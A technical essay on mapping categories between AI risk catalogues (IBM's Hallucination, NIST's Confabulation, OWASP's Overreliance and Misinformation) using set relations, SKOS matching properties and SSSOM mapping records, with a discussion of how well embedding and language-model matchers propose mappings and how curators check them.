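A *supportive* mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. If the hospital has a policy that a human must oversee medical advice, the nurse's review *supports* that policy. A curator can add that the review is an *example of* how to meet the policy (other ways would also work), that it is *integral to* the policy (the policy can't be met without it), or that it *precedes* the policy (the review must be in place first). Supportive mappings can also record that two items are identical, equivalent or contradictory. They suit controls and requirements but make little sense between two risks, because a risk such as Confabulation is not a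 goal.

A *structural* mapping copies the parent and child links of a hierarchy, such as the link between IBM's Robustness and Hallucination. It requires no judgement from the curator, but it doesn't show how Hallucination relates to a category in another catalogue.

A *set theory* mapping compares what two items cover. It works best when the items are of the same kind, so it is the natural style for two risk categories.

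Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four styles can link a part of a system to the threats against it and their countermeasures. An AI risk ontology needs such links constantly, so it has to take them from a schema like AIRO.

### Five relations between sets

Before using set theory, a curator has to decide what the sets contain. For Hallucination and Confabulation, the obvious choice is model outputs. Let A be all the outputs that fit IBM's definition and B all those that fit NIST's. Scarfone and colleagues define their five relations in words, and those definitions translate into set notation as follows.

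| Relation of A to B | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A = B | Both cover the same cases |
| Subset of | A ⊊ B | B covers everything in A and more |
| Superset of | A ⊋ B | A covers everything in B and more |
| Intersects with | A ∩ B ≠ ∅, A ⊄ B and B ⊄ A | They share some cases, and each has cases of its own |
| No relationship | A ∩ B = ∅ | They share no cases |

If neither set is empty, exactly one of the five relations holds. Two curators who read the definitions the same way must therefore choose the same relation. If they choose different ones, they can look for the case they disagree on.

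IBM's Hallucination *intersects with* NIST's Confabulation. Most made-up answers fit both definitions, but hedged ones fit only IBM's, and errors copied from the training data fit only NIST's.

That relation is correct but gives the hospital little information, because it is the same whether the two categories share 99% of their cases or 1%. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style when few pairs merely intersect, as with two versions of one standard. Far more pairs merely intersect across AI risk catalogues, so a curator who records "intersects with" should also write down which cases fall outside the overlap.

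Curators can also record a subset relation in the wrong direction. One of NIST's cybersecurity requirements is that an organisation manage and protect physical access to its assets. A similar privacy requirement is only to manage physical access to data and devices. NIST records the cybersecurity requirement as the superset because it demands more. In a risk definition, however, each extra condition makes the category smaller. For example, NIST's condition that a confabulation be stated with confidence excludes some outputs. A curator who compared only the wording could call Confabulation larger than a category without that condition, even though it covers fewer outputs.

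Scarfone and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring a *rationale* with every set relation. The rationale records whether the curator compared the items' wording (*syntactic*), their meaning (*semantic*), or the results of carrying them out (*functional*).

Their example uses two nearly identical requirements about managing identities and credentials. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers to authorised "devices, users and processes", and its Privacy Framework to authorised "individuals, processes, and devices". Under a syntactic rationale, the two requirements intersect because each has a word that the other lacks. Under a semantic rationale, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their two documents. If users are only some of the individuals, the cybersecurity requirement is a subset of the privacy requirement. NIST's published mapping records the pair as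 semantically equal.

The functional rationale is hard to apply to risks, because a risk such as hallucination isn't an action that someone carries out. The nearest equivalent is probably to ask whether the same safeguards work against both risks. This test can link categories that differ in meaning, such as overreliance and hallucination. OWASP's *LLM09*, the entry on Overreliance, recommends warning users about errors, which makes them less trusting. It also recommends checking outputs against trusted sources and improving the model, which address the false answers.

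### The SKOS matching properties

W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five properties for linking concepts in different catalogues, and it defines them by how the concepts can be used. Two concepts match exactly if a curator is highly confident that people can use them interchangeably in a wide range of search applications, and closely if they are interchangeable in some. The set relations in this table are therefore only the nearest equivalents of these properties.

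| SKOS property | "A [property] B" means | Nearest set relation | Same in both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | A and B are interchangeable for most searches | Equal | Yes |
| closeMatch | A and B are interchangeable for some searches | None (could be any of the first four) | Yes |
| broadMatch | B is broader than A | A is a subset of B | No, the reverse is narrowMatch |
| narrowMatch | B is narrower than A | A is a superset of B | No, the reverse is broadMatch |
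| relatedMatch | A and B are associated in some other way | None (the two may share no cases) | Yes |
| No property | | Intersects with | |
| No property | | No relationship | |

"Confabulation broadMatch Misinformation" means that Confabulation *has a broader match* in Misinformation, so Misinformation is the broader category. People often read broadMatch backwards and take Confabulation to be the broader one.

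Even exactMatch keeps the two entries separate. OWL has a stronger relation, sameAs, which declares two entries to be the same thing. If a curator linked Hallucination and Confabulation with sameAs, a reasoner would give each of them both names and place each in both catalogues, so the publishers' entries would no longer be separate. exactMatch is also the only one of the five relations that carries over along a chain of mappings. If A is an exactMatch for B, and B for C, then A is an exactMatch for C, which matters when people combine several catalogues.

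In SKOS, a pair with an exactMatch can't also have a broadMatch, narrowMatch or relatedMatch, and a pair with a relatedMatch can't also have a broadMatch or narrowMatch. A pair can have both a closeMatch and a broadMatch, so a curator can record that one category is slightly wider than another but close enough for searching.

SKOS has no property for partial overlap, which is a serious gap for risk catalogues, and W3C left it out on purpose. An early draft had "majorMatch" and "minorMatch", for concepts that overlapped by more or less than 50%. The proposal to drop them, W3C's *SKOS ISSUE-39 ConceptualMappingLinks* (2006), calls the threshold arbitrary, since somebody else might want three bands. An earlier version of the proposal had a single "overlappingMatch", but its editors removed this too because they thought that having both "overlapping" and "related" would confuse users and that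 "related" was broad enough for most cases of overlap.

Their argument makes sense for a library, where a reader looking for books on a subject probably doesn't mind whether a suggested heading overlaps with that subject or is merely associated with it. The difference matters for the hospital, because a test for one risk provides some evidence about an overlapping risk but none about a merely associated one. The proposal suggests that users define their own more specific kinds of relatedMatch, so a risk ontology could record the difference by defining "overlaps with" as one of them.

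### Choosing relations for Hallucination and its neighbours

OWASP's categories make the running example harder, because OWASP changed the subject between editions. There are five definitions to compare:

- **IBM, Hallucination.** The content is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input", in the wording that Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce.
- **NIST, Confabulation.** The model states false content with confidence, and it may mislead users.
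- **OWASP version 1.1, Overreliance.** The trouble comes when "people or systems trust this information without oversight or confirmation".
- **OWASP 2025, Misinformation.** OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines it as "false or misleading information that appears credible".
- **OWASP 2026, Misinformation.** The information may be incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it must look credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

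The last change reflects how people now use language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new list, describes the 2025 entry as mostly about users who trust fluent answers too much. The 2026 edition also covers answers that go straight into another program, where, in OWASP's words, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

The next table gives a relation for each of the ten pairs, and the set relations are based on a semantic rationale. The first category in each pair is the subject, so "subset of" and broadMatch both mean that the second category is wider. The last column gives a choice that another careful curator could defend.

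| Pair | Set relation | SKOS property | What a second curator might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Confabulation | Intersects with | closeMatch | exactMatch, if hedged answers and copied errors don't matter for the purpose |
| Hallucination, Overreliance | No relationship | relatedMatch | closeMatch, because OWASP's entry also describes the false answer |
| Confabulation, Overreliance | No relationship | relatedMatch | closeMatch, because NIST's definition mentions misled users as well |
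| Hallucination, Misinformation 2025 | Intersects with | broadMatch | relatedMatch, because OWASP calls hallucination a cause of misinformation |
| Confabulation, Misinformation 2025 | Subset of | broadMatch | exactMatch, if a credible falsehood is much the same as a confident one |
| Overreliance, Misinformation 2025 | No relationship | relatedMatch | closeMatch, if the new category is meant to replace the old one |
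| Hallucination, Misinformation 2026 | Intersects with | broadMatch | relatedMatch, because hallucination is still listed as a cause |
| Confabulation, Misinformation 2026 | Subset of | broadMatch | closeMatch, if people read all of the system's answers |
| Overreliance, Misinformation 2026 | No relationship | relatedMatch | closeMatch, because both cover systems that act on false information |
| Misinformation 2025, Misinformation 2026 | Subset of | broadMatch | exactMatch, because the 2025 entry already gives unsupported claims as an example |

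In the rows for Overreliance, the same pair is marked "no relationship" in one column and "related" in the next, and both entries are correct. A false answer is an output and overreliance is misplaced trust, so no case belongs to both sets. The two are still related, since false answers do harm largely because people trust them, but set theory can't express that connection.

The second curator still has a decent argument, based on OWASP's text. According to its opening, overreliance can occur when a model produces errors "in an authoritative manner", and its first example of the vulnerability combines a confidently wrong answer with a lack of checks. Someone who mapped the whole entry, rather than just the idea in its title, could reasonably find that it overlaps with Hallucination.

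Strictly, Hallucination and Misinformation overlap without either containing the other. An absurd answer that nobody would believe can be a hallucination, but it isn't misinformation because it doesn't appear credible. An answer can also misinform by leaving something out, without being a hallucination, if every sentence in it agrees with the source. SKOS can't express this partial overlap. broadMatch from Hallucination to Misinformation seems the best approximation, because absurd answers are a small exception and Misinformation is the wider category. closeMatch would hide that difference in scope.

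A curator who prefers relatedMatch here treats hallucination as a process inside the model and misinformation as its product. OWASP's 2025 entry supports that reading, since it names hallucination as a major cause of misinformation, along with biased training data and incomplete information. *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide from Mapping Commons, the project that maintains SSSOM, also supports relatedMatch under that reading, because it reserves broad and narrow matches for things of the same kind and uses "related" for direct counterparts of a different kind, such as an apple and an apple tree. However, IBM defines hallucination by the content that results, so its category is the same kind of thing as misinformation.

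Both choices are reasonable, but SKOS doesn't allow a broadMatch and a relatedMatch between the same two concepts in one graph. Someone has to pick one or keep the curators' records in separate graphs.

### SSSOM, field by field

SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, is a format for keeping such records. *A Simple Standard for Ontological Mappings 2023* (Matentzoglu, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes how it grew out of work on scientific data, which has much the same problem as AI risks. Medicine, for example, has dozens of widely used disease vocabularies that rarely converge into one. The first version of SSSOM came out in December 2021. A mapping file is essentially a spreadsheet with one mapping per row and a header describing the whole set.

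AI Atlas Nexus stores its mappings in this format. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* uses the following example to show contributors how to write a row. The comment field identifies the row as a sample, and IBM has not reviewed the mapping.

| Field | Value in IBM's sample | What the field records |
|---|---|---|
| subject_id | new_prefix:my-risk-1-id | The identifier of the category that the curator is mapping (a placeholder here) |
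| subject_label | Violent Crimes | Its name |
| predicate_id | skos:relatedMatch | The mapping relation |
| object_id | ibm-risk-atlas:atlas-harmful-output | The identifier of the category at the other end |
| object_label | Harmful output | Its name |
| mapping_justification | semapv:ManualMappingCuration | How somebody arrived at the mapping, in this case by hand |
| author_id | my_author_email_address | Who vouches for it (a placeholder here) |
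| mapping_date | 2025-03-31 | When they made it |
| comment | A sample mapping | Anything else |
| confidence | Not filled in | How sure the author is, from 0 to 1 |
| predicate_modifier | Not filled in | "Not", if the author denies the relation |

Of these fields, only the two identifiers, the relation and the justification are compulsory. Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model* requires software to refuse a mapping that lacks any of them, apart from a special case for plain text without an identifier. Even these four fields are a large improvement on an ordinary crosswalk, which usually has only the two identifiers.

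Each mapping is a triple of subject, relation and object, read from left to right. The header of IBM's sample describes mappings from the IBM Atlas to the AILuminate benchmark, but the row runs the other way, from "Violent Crimes" to IBM's category for harmful output. The direction doesn't matter here because the row uses relatedMatch, which means the same in both directions. If the curator had chosen broadMatch, which seems more informative for these two names, anyone who relied on the header would have concluded that violent crimes are a broader category than harmful output.

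A risk ontology can also use relations from outside SKOS, such as NIST's "intersects with" or one it defines itself, such as "contributes to", because SSSOM software must accept any relation. A curator could then record that hallucination contributes to overreliance, which is far more useful than recording that the two are related. But other people's software won't be able to interpret a home-made relation unless its author publishes a definition.

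The **justification** field has a slightly misleading name, because it records how a mapping was made and not the argument for it. "Manual curation" means that a person made the mapping, and "lexical matching" means that a program compared names, which is one of several ways to generate candidates. The curator's reason for choosing closeMatch over exactMatch has to go in the comment, or in another field for the rule that the curator applied.

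**Author and date.** SSSOM records a mapping's author separately from the person who compiled the file, since they may differ. It also has fields for the editions of the two catalogues, which the date can't replace. These fields are essential for OWASP, which used the number LLM09 for Overreliance in one edition and for Misinformation in the next.

Matentzoglu and colleagues define a mapping's **confidence** as how certain someone is that the mapping is true. An exactMatch with a confidence of 0.7 means that the curator is 70% sure the categories are interchangeable, not that they share 70% of their cases. If the field is empty, Mapping Commons' *Confidence* advises software that estimates confidence to assume 1.0. This default is risky because it treats a curator who forgot the field as completely certain.

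SSSOM also lets a reviewer record agreement with a mapping on a scale from −1 to 1. Mapping Commons suggests one way of combining a reviewer's agreement *r* with the author's confidence *c*:

f(c, r) = (1 − |r|) × c + |r| × (r + 1) / 2

If the reviewer is undecided (*r* = 0), the author's confidence is unchanged. Full agreement makes the result 1 and full disagreement makes it 0, regardless of the author's confidence. Suppose an author records an exactMatch between Hallucination and Confabulation with a confidence of 0.9, and a reviewer mildly disagrees, at −0.5. The result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.575. Oddly, a reviewer who mildly *agrees*, at 0.5, also lowers the author's confidence, to 0.825. A reviewer who would have preferred closeMatch should add a separate row, because a single number can't record that preference.

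**Negation.** A row with "Not" in the modifier field records that a relation does *not* hold. In an example from Mapping Commons, a program compared names and proposed, with a confidence of 0.65, that Rocky Mountain spotted fever was an exact match for the vaccine against it. A curator recorded that it was not. Without such a record, the next person to run the program would probably get the same bad suggestion and have to reject it. Matentzoglu and colleagues report that in 2023 Biomappings, a collection of biomedical mappings, had 10,306 confirmed predictions and 1,566 rejected ones.

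A negated row means that one particular relation does not hold, but a weaker one may still hold. SSSOM has a different value, "NoTermFound", for a category that has no counterpart in the other catalogue.

For the running example, a curator might write these two records, here with shortened names:

A mapping record can link IBM's Hallucination, as the subject, to NIST's Confabulation, as the object, with the relation closeMatch. In this example, the justification is manual curation, the author is Curator A, the date is 2026-12-05, and the confidence is 0.9. The comment field holds the differences between the two definitions, which are that only IBM's covers hedged errors and only NIST's covers errors copied from training data.

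subject         IBM: Hallucination
modifier        Not
relation        exactMatch
object          OWASP 1.1: Overreliance
justification   manual curation
author          Curator A
date            2026-12-05
confidence      1.0
comment         One is a false answer, the other is trust in it.
```

### How the purpose changes the answer

Mapping Commons' guide advises curators to judge a mapping by whether it is fit for a purpose, not by whether it is correct or wrong. Under the guide's procedure, when two categories are roughly the same, the curator records the mapping as exact if the remaining difference is acceptable for the intended use, and as close if it is not.

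For the hospital's original question, Hallucination and Confabulation can be treated as an exact match. A buyer searching for tests of Confabulation wants to find Test-12, and hiding it because of a few hedged answers would be unhelpful.

Suppose the hospital now wants to compare error rates from several suppliers. The chatbot company runs Test-12 on 1,000 questions and finds 50 hallucinations by IBM's definition, 15 of them hedged. The chatbot also confidently repeats five errors from its training data. By NIST's definition, it has produced 35 + 5 = 40 confabulations. Its rate is 5% by IBM's definition and 4% by NIST's, which could change its place in a ranking, so the mapping can't be exact for this purpose. The guide warns that many programs that merge knowledge graphs combine all exact matches into a single entry. Nobody could then tell which definition a rate was based on.

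The guide discourages closeMatch because almost any two similar things are close in the literal sense. The criticism is fair, but SKOS has no better relation for two categories that mostly overlap. A comment that names the exceptions, as in the record above, removes most of the vagueness.

The purpose matters even more for Overreliance. Suppose the chatbot company filed its staff training and on-screen warnings under that category and wants to refile them under OWASP's 2025 list. A closeMatch to Misinformation works well for this, because the 2025 entry discusses overreliance as a related issue and recommends training users and labelling AI-generated content. But if the hospital asks for evidence that the chatbot's answers are accurate, the same closeMatch would lead it to a training course for nurses. relatedMatch is the right choice for that purpose, and software should not treat anything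 found through it as evidence.

Recording the strictest relation that the curator can defend, and letting users relax it, takes less work than making a separate set of mappings for each purpose. Scarfone and colleagues point out that software can turn any mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the relation. Changing a bare link to "subset of" requires somebody to read both definitions again. The hospital's search tool could therefore follow every exact, close and broad match, while its reporting tool accepted only equal categories, and both could use the same file.

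Strict relations take longer to establish. Mapping Commons estimates that a quick check of a suggested mapping takes 10 to 100 seconds, and a careful one usually takes 10 to 30 minutes. Carefully checking the ten pairs in the running example would therefore take from 1 hour 40 minutes to 5 hours. Careful checking is too slow for every pair of entries in a large collection, but reasonable for the few mappings that a company intends to use as evidence.

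## Finding candidate mappings and checking them

Someone has to notice that two categories might correspond before a curator can choose between closeMatch and broadMatch. The IBM Atlas has 67 risks, by the count in IBM's project notebook, and NIST's profile has 12, which makes 804 pairs to check. Mapping Commons estimates that a quick check takes 10 to 100 seconds, so one person would need about 2 to 22 hours to check every pair. Careful checks of 10 to 30 minutes each would take 134 to 402 hours.

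A person can do the first pass by hand for these two catalogues. Most pairs, such as Hallucination and Environmental Impacts, are obviously unrelated, and twelve names are few enough to remember while reading IBM's list. The MIT repository's 1,725 entries, however, make 115,575 pairs with IBM's 67 risks, which would take about 321 hours to review at ten seconds a pair. Programs can reduce that work by proposing a short list of candidates for people to check.

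### The two automatic methods in AI Atlas Nexus

IBM provides two methods for proposing mappings, both of which it labels experimental. Each takes two lists of risks and produces draft rows for an SSSOM file.

The "semantic" method uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Matching with embeddings usually takes four steps:

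1. The program computes an embedding for each existing risk, for example NIST's twelve.
2. It computes an embedding for the new risk, for example IBM's Hallucination.
3. It compares the new embedding with each of the others, usually by cosine similarity: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.
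4. It proposes the closest risk, or every risk above a chosen cut-off.

The "inference" method uses a language model to check whether the risks might be related, so a yes doesn't establish which mapping relation holds. IBM's sample code uses one of the company's own models, built for programming, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, so a second run at this setting could give a different answer for the same pair.

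IBM also supplies a script that runs both methods and puts all their proposals in one file, so a pair that both methods find appears twice. The next step in the notebook is "essential human verification". For this step, IBM's instructions for contributors have only one line, "Verify the TSV mappings are correct."

The mappings already in Nexus suggest that this step needs more than one line. In IBM's published session from November 2025, AILuminate's "Violent Crimes" has 18 related entries, four of them repeats. Most are sensible, such as NIST's category for dangerous, violent or hateful content. But the list also includes OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure and IBM's "Groundedness", which is about whether an answer sticks to its source material. The printout gives only the related risks' identifiers, without the SSSOM justification, so a user can't see whether a program or a person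 made these links.

### What automatic matching gets wrong

A program that compares only names will link two catalogues' entries on "privacy" even if the entries describe different risks. It will also miss the match between "Hallucination" and "Confabulation", because the names share no words. Comparing embeddings of the full definitions helps find that match, since both definitions are about false content.

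Similarity scores can mislead when matching AI risk definitions, because the definitions share so much vocabulary. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) maps 14 topics from 7,787 news articles to the MIT repository's subdomains. It notes that a topic and a definition may look similar simply because both contain words common in any discussion of AI risk. The paper therefore compares each similarity score with a baseline matched for word frequency and counts only the similarity above that baseline. Anyone matching risk catalogues could easily make the same correction.

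Another problem is that a search for the closest category always finds one, even when nothing fits. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026), which uses such a search to sort risks in company filings, calls this the "spurious mapping problem" and uses a language model to filter out the bad matches. By design, NIST's attack taxonomy has no counterpart to Confabulation, but a search for the closest entry would still return some attack.

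Cosine similarity also can't show which of two concepts is broader. The score for Confabulation and Misinformation is the same in either order, but "has a broader match in" is true in only one direction. In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this limitation on four pairs of medical and food ontologies. For part of each test, they removed the exact counterpart from the target ontology, so the right answer was the next broader concept. Two general-purpose embedding models ranked that concept first in only 0.4% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

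### Precision, recall and F1

To score a matching program, researchers compare its proposals with a reference set of mappings that they take to be correct. The three usual measures are:

- **Precision** = correct proposals / all proposals
- **Recall** = correct proposals / all mappings in the reference set
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose curators decide that 40 of the 804 IBM–NIST pairs belong together, and a program proposes 50 pairs, 30 of which are among the 40. Its precision is 30/50 = 0.60, its recall is 30/40 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. Accuracy would be a bad measure because a program that proposed nothing would be right about 764 of the 804 pairs, or 95%.

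Recall matters more than precision if a person will review every proposal, because the reviewer can reject a wrong proposal in a minute or so, but nobody will look at a pair that the program missed. Precision matters more for mappings that are used without review.

The scorer also has to decide whether a match must have the right relation to count as correct. If the program proposes an exactMatch and the reference set has a broadMatch, the program has found the right pair but given the wrong relation. Ignoring the relation is fine when scoring a search tool, but it sets too low a standard for a mapping that a company wants to use as evidence.

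### Agreement between curators

All three measures depend on the reference set, and for risk catalogues that set is just what some curators decided. One way to test it is to have two curators judge the same pairs separately. Suppose they judge 100 pairs:

| | Curator B: related | Curator B: unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Curator A: related** | 20 | 10 |
| **Curator A: unrelated** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 pairs, but they would agree on many pairs even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

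κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each curator calls 30% of the pairs related, so by chance both would say "related" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs and "unrelated" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That makes pₑ = 0.58 and κ = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The curators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The correction matters even more when few pairs are related, as in a full comparison of two catalogues. Suppose two curators judge 100 pairs. Both say "related" on 2 pairs and "unrelated" on 94, and each says "related" on 2 pairs that the other calls "unrelated". They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.48, slightly lower than before.

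A low kappa often reflects an unclear question rather than careless curators. Itoku, Theil and colleagues at Amazon report an example in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025). Four annotators judged whether the first concept in each of 973 pairs was essential to the second. They were unanimous on only 22% of the pairs, compared with the 12.5% expected from coin flips. The group then discussed the disputed pairs for about four minutes each, which took roughly 50 hours in total.

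Much of the trouble came from a rating scale with words like "significant" and "beneficial", which the annotators understood differently. A frequency scale replaced it, on which only "always" counted as essential. By that rule, speaking is essential to mentoring but writing is not. Curators of risk mappings could similarly agree on a rule and a few examples for "close" and "related" before they start.

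Curators can agree on a mapping that is wrong. Two curators who misread OWASP's definition in the same way will have a perfect kappa, and so may two who accept whatever the program suggested. It is therefore safer to hide the program's suggestions from at least one curator for the pairs used to measure agreement.

### How well language models match categories

No published test seems to measure the precision and recall of automatic mapping between two AI risk catalogues. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) performs a similar task, using a language model to assign the risks in the MIT repository to a taxonomy from DeepMind. It runs the model three times and keeps the categories that come up at least twice. This removes unstable answers but not mistakes that the model repeats.

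The closest measured evidence is on links between AI risks and security controls. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) describes a model of what software engineers must do to make an application secure, and compares it with 31 outside sources, ten of which are about AI systems or agents. Farinha added five of these ten last, including the 2025 OWASP list for LLM applications, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy, to test whether recent AI material would need a new structure. A small embedding model produced 18,673 links between the sources and the security model's elements, using a cut-off of about 0.41. Farinha checked 30 of these links and 30 from a separate set of curated mappings, and judged 63% of the sampled embedding links wrong, compared with 17% of the sampled curated ones.

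With samples this small, the true error rates could be anywhere from about 46% to 78% for the raw embedding links and from 7% to 34% for the curated mappings. Farinha also made the curated mappings, did the checking alone, and curated none for the five AI sources added last. Still, the gap is large enough to show that raw embedding links at this cut-off are a poor basis for an ontology. A higher cut-off would remove some errors but also lose links. Even at 0.41, only 267 of the 404 items (66%) in those five sources had any link, short of Farinha's 70% target.

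The paper also corrects a claim in Farinha's earlier preprints that the embedding links agreed with two outside references on 100% and 97.5% of items. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, agreement was still 98.2% and 97.3%, because the measure counted two items as agreeing if any of their links fell in the same one of ten broad domains, which nearly always happened. Under a stricter measure, which required the same top-ranked objective, agreement fell to 20% and 10%. In a similar test of the curated mappings, 43% of pairs had the same main objective, compared with 9% after shuffling.

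Most other tests come from medicine, where large ontologies already have reference mappings. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to LogMap, a matching program, and used it only to judge pairs that LogMap had marked as uncertain. They tested it on nine matching tasks in anatomy and medicine. On the uncertain pairs, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct mappings and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. This raised LogMap's average precision from 0.81 to 0.85 and lowered its recall from 0.69 to 0.68. In most tasks, the results were about as good as with a simulated expert who was wrong 20% of the time.

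Asking a model about all 804 IBM–NIST pairs would cost very little, at most four cents per thousand questions, but the model might accept many wrong pairs. Suppose 40 pairs are correct and the model has the same error rates as on LogMap's uncertain pairs. It would accept 33 of the correct pairs and 208 of the 764 wrong ones, for a precision of only 0.14. The real precision should be much higher, because most wrong pairs are easy to reject. Still, when nearly all the pairs are wrong, a model that does decently on a balanced test can give a curator far more bad suggestions than good ones.

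Lushnei and colleagues tested only whether two concepts are the same. Song and colleagues also tested broader matches, and required the program to find both the right concept and the right relation. All the methods in this table use GPT-4.1-mini, and the ranges cover the four datasets:

| Method | Correct when an equal concept exists | Correct when only a broader one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks from the five closest concepts by embedding | 71–98% | 3–36% |
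| Model also sees the concepts just above and below those five, and reasons step by step | 79–98% | 16–48% |
| AgentMap, which first looks for an equal concept and then searches up the hierarchy | 75–98% | 17–51% |

Scores for broader matches are low partly because only the nearest broader concept counts as correct. In the first method, the model also can't pick a concept that the embedding search left out of the five candidates. On one dataset, removing AgentMap's search up the hierarchy cut its accuracy on broader matches from 35% to 15%. NIST's twelve risks and OWASP's ten have no hierarchy to search, so AgentMap would lose its main advantage on these catalogues, where broader matches are common.

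The Amazon study has the most impressive score, an F1 of 0.97 against 0.68 for the human annotators, but the comparison is unfair to the humans. The 0.68 compares their first judgements, made before they had agreed on what the question meant, with their final answers. The language models benefited from the rules the annotators had worked out. With a one-sentence instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.62, or 0.76 with extended reasoning. Adding the annotators' guidelines raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.85, and Itoku and colleagues reached 0.97 after further work on the prompts and examples.

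These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. A stronger model would still need written instructions on whether the curator wants to treat hedged errors as hallucinations.

### Links that need a quotation

Another way to limit bad links is to require evidence for each one. *A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) does this for a graph built from 780 research papers on attacks against AI models and defences against them. The software divides each paper into chunks and extracts attacks, defences and the relations between them, using only the classes and relations in a fixed ontology. It then adds a triple to the graph only if it can attach a supporting quotation from the same paper. If one paper reports that a defence mitigates an attack and another reports that the attack bypasses it, the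 graph keeps both claims with their quotations.

Experts checked a set of 600 triples and found a precision of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.84, which imply a recall of about 0.77. A well-structured prompt without the full pipeline had an F1 of 0.83, so the pipeline improves accuracy only slightly. Its main benefit is that a reader can check any link in seconds. However, a quotation proves only that a paper makes a claim, which may be wrong.

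The graph links attacks to defences, and researchers often write about those links. They rarely write that IBM's Hallucination is broader or narrower than another publisher's category. For mappings between catalogues, a program could instead be required to quote the phrases in the two definitions that support its choice of relation. Ordinary software can confirm that the phrases appear in the definitions, which catches invented evidence. A curator would still have to judge whether the phrases justify the relation.

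### Predict, then curate

Biomappings, a collection of biomedical mappings, has the most developed process for combining automated predictions with human review. A script writes proposed mappings to a predictions file. Curators review them on a web page, which saves their decisions to a shared repository. The project keeps separate files for accepted, rejected, unsure and unreviewed mappings. An "unsure" file would be useful for risk catalogues too, because it lets curators move on without having to accept or reject a mapping.

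The prediction step can be simple. According to Biomappings' *Adding Predictions*, comparing names and synonyms usually does 80–90% of the job if the vocabularies provide reasonable ones. *GenOM* (2025) supports this for medicine, where its language-model matcher's F1 was on average only 5.5% and 15.7% higher than that of two simple name-matching programs. AI risk catalogues seldom list synonyms, so name matching should do much worse on them. Adding "confabulation" as a synonym in IBM's entry for Hallucination would take almost no effort and would let every future program match that pair.

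About 87% of the predictions that curators had reviewed were right, according to Matentzoglu and colleagues' counts for 2023. That precision is respectable, though curators may have started with the easier cases. Review is the bottleneck. *Prediction and curation of missing biomedical identifier mappings with Biomappings* (Hoyt, Hoyt and Gyori, 2023) reported 9,274 curated mappings and 40,691 predicted ones, more than four predictions for each curated mapping. Anyone who uses the collection as evidence therefore has to keep curated and predicted mappings separate.

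The software is no longer limited to biology. Biomappings (2026) moved its general code into a separate tool in April, and *SSSOM Curator*, from Germany's national research data infrastructure (NFDI), supports the same steps of predicting, reviewing and publishing mappings for any vocabulary. Since Nexus already stores its mappings in SSSOM, IBM could probably adopt SSSOM Curator without changing its format.

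Curators see only the pairs the predictor proposes, so this routine doesn't show them which good mappings it missed. To estimate how many it missed, they can check a random sample of the other pairs. In the earlier example, the program didn't propose 754 of the 804 IBM–NIST pairs. If a curator checked a random 100 of those and found one good mapping, there would probably be seven or eight among all 754, although an estimate based on a single find is very rough.

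## Combining mappings across several catalogues

A mapping connects two catalogues, but a company often has to answer questions about a third. Suppose the hospital asks about a risk on OWASP's list, and the chatbot company has filed its tests under the IBM Atlas. If nobody has mapped OWASP's list to the Atlas, a program can still follow one mapping from OWASP to NIST and another from NIST to IBM. Whether the test it finds is relevant depends on which relations the two mappings use and whether both are correct.

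### Every pair or one hub

Vejsbjerg and colleagues report that AI Atlas Nexus comes with nine taxonomies. Mapping every pair takes 36 sets of mappings, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* catalogues, while using one of the nine as a hub and mapping the others to it takes eight. With a hub, adding a tenth catalogue takes one new set instead of nine, and a new edition of a catalogue means rechecking one set instead of eight. If the hub itself has a new edition, curators have to recheck every set.

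IBM gives contributors sample code for both designs. One sample proposes mappings from a new list to the IBM Atlas only, which makes the Atlas a hub. The other proposes mappings from the list to nearly every taxonomy in Nexus.

The number of mapping sets is a poor measure of how much work a hub saves, because the sets differ in size. The IBM Atlas has 67 risks, NIST's profile and AILuminate have 12 each, and OWASP's LLM list has 10. Mapping every pair of these catalogues takes six sets, and curators or programs have to compare 2,662 pairs of categories. Using any one catalogue as the hub reduces the six sets to three. With the Atlas as the hub, there are still 2,278 pairs to compare, a saving of 14%. With NIST's profile as the hub, there are 1,068, a saving of 60%.

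A hub therefore saves the most work when it is short, and a short hub usually has broad categories. Scarfone and colleagues describe the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where mapping a product's functions to NIST's 20 families of security controls is faster than mapping them to the individual controls, but usually less valuable to users. They also warn that mapping a document's 1,000 most detailed items may take far too long and produce detail that nobody wants.

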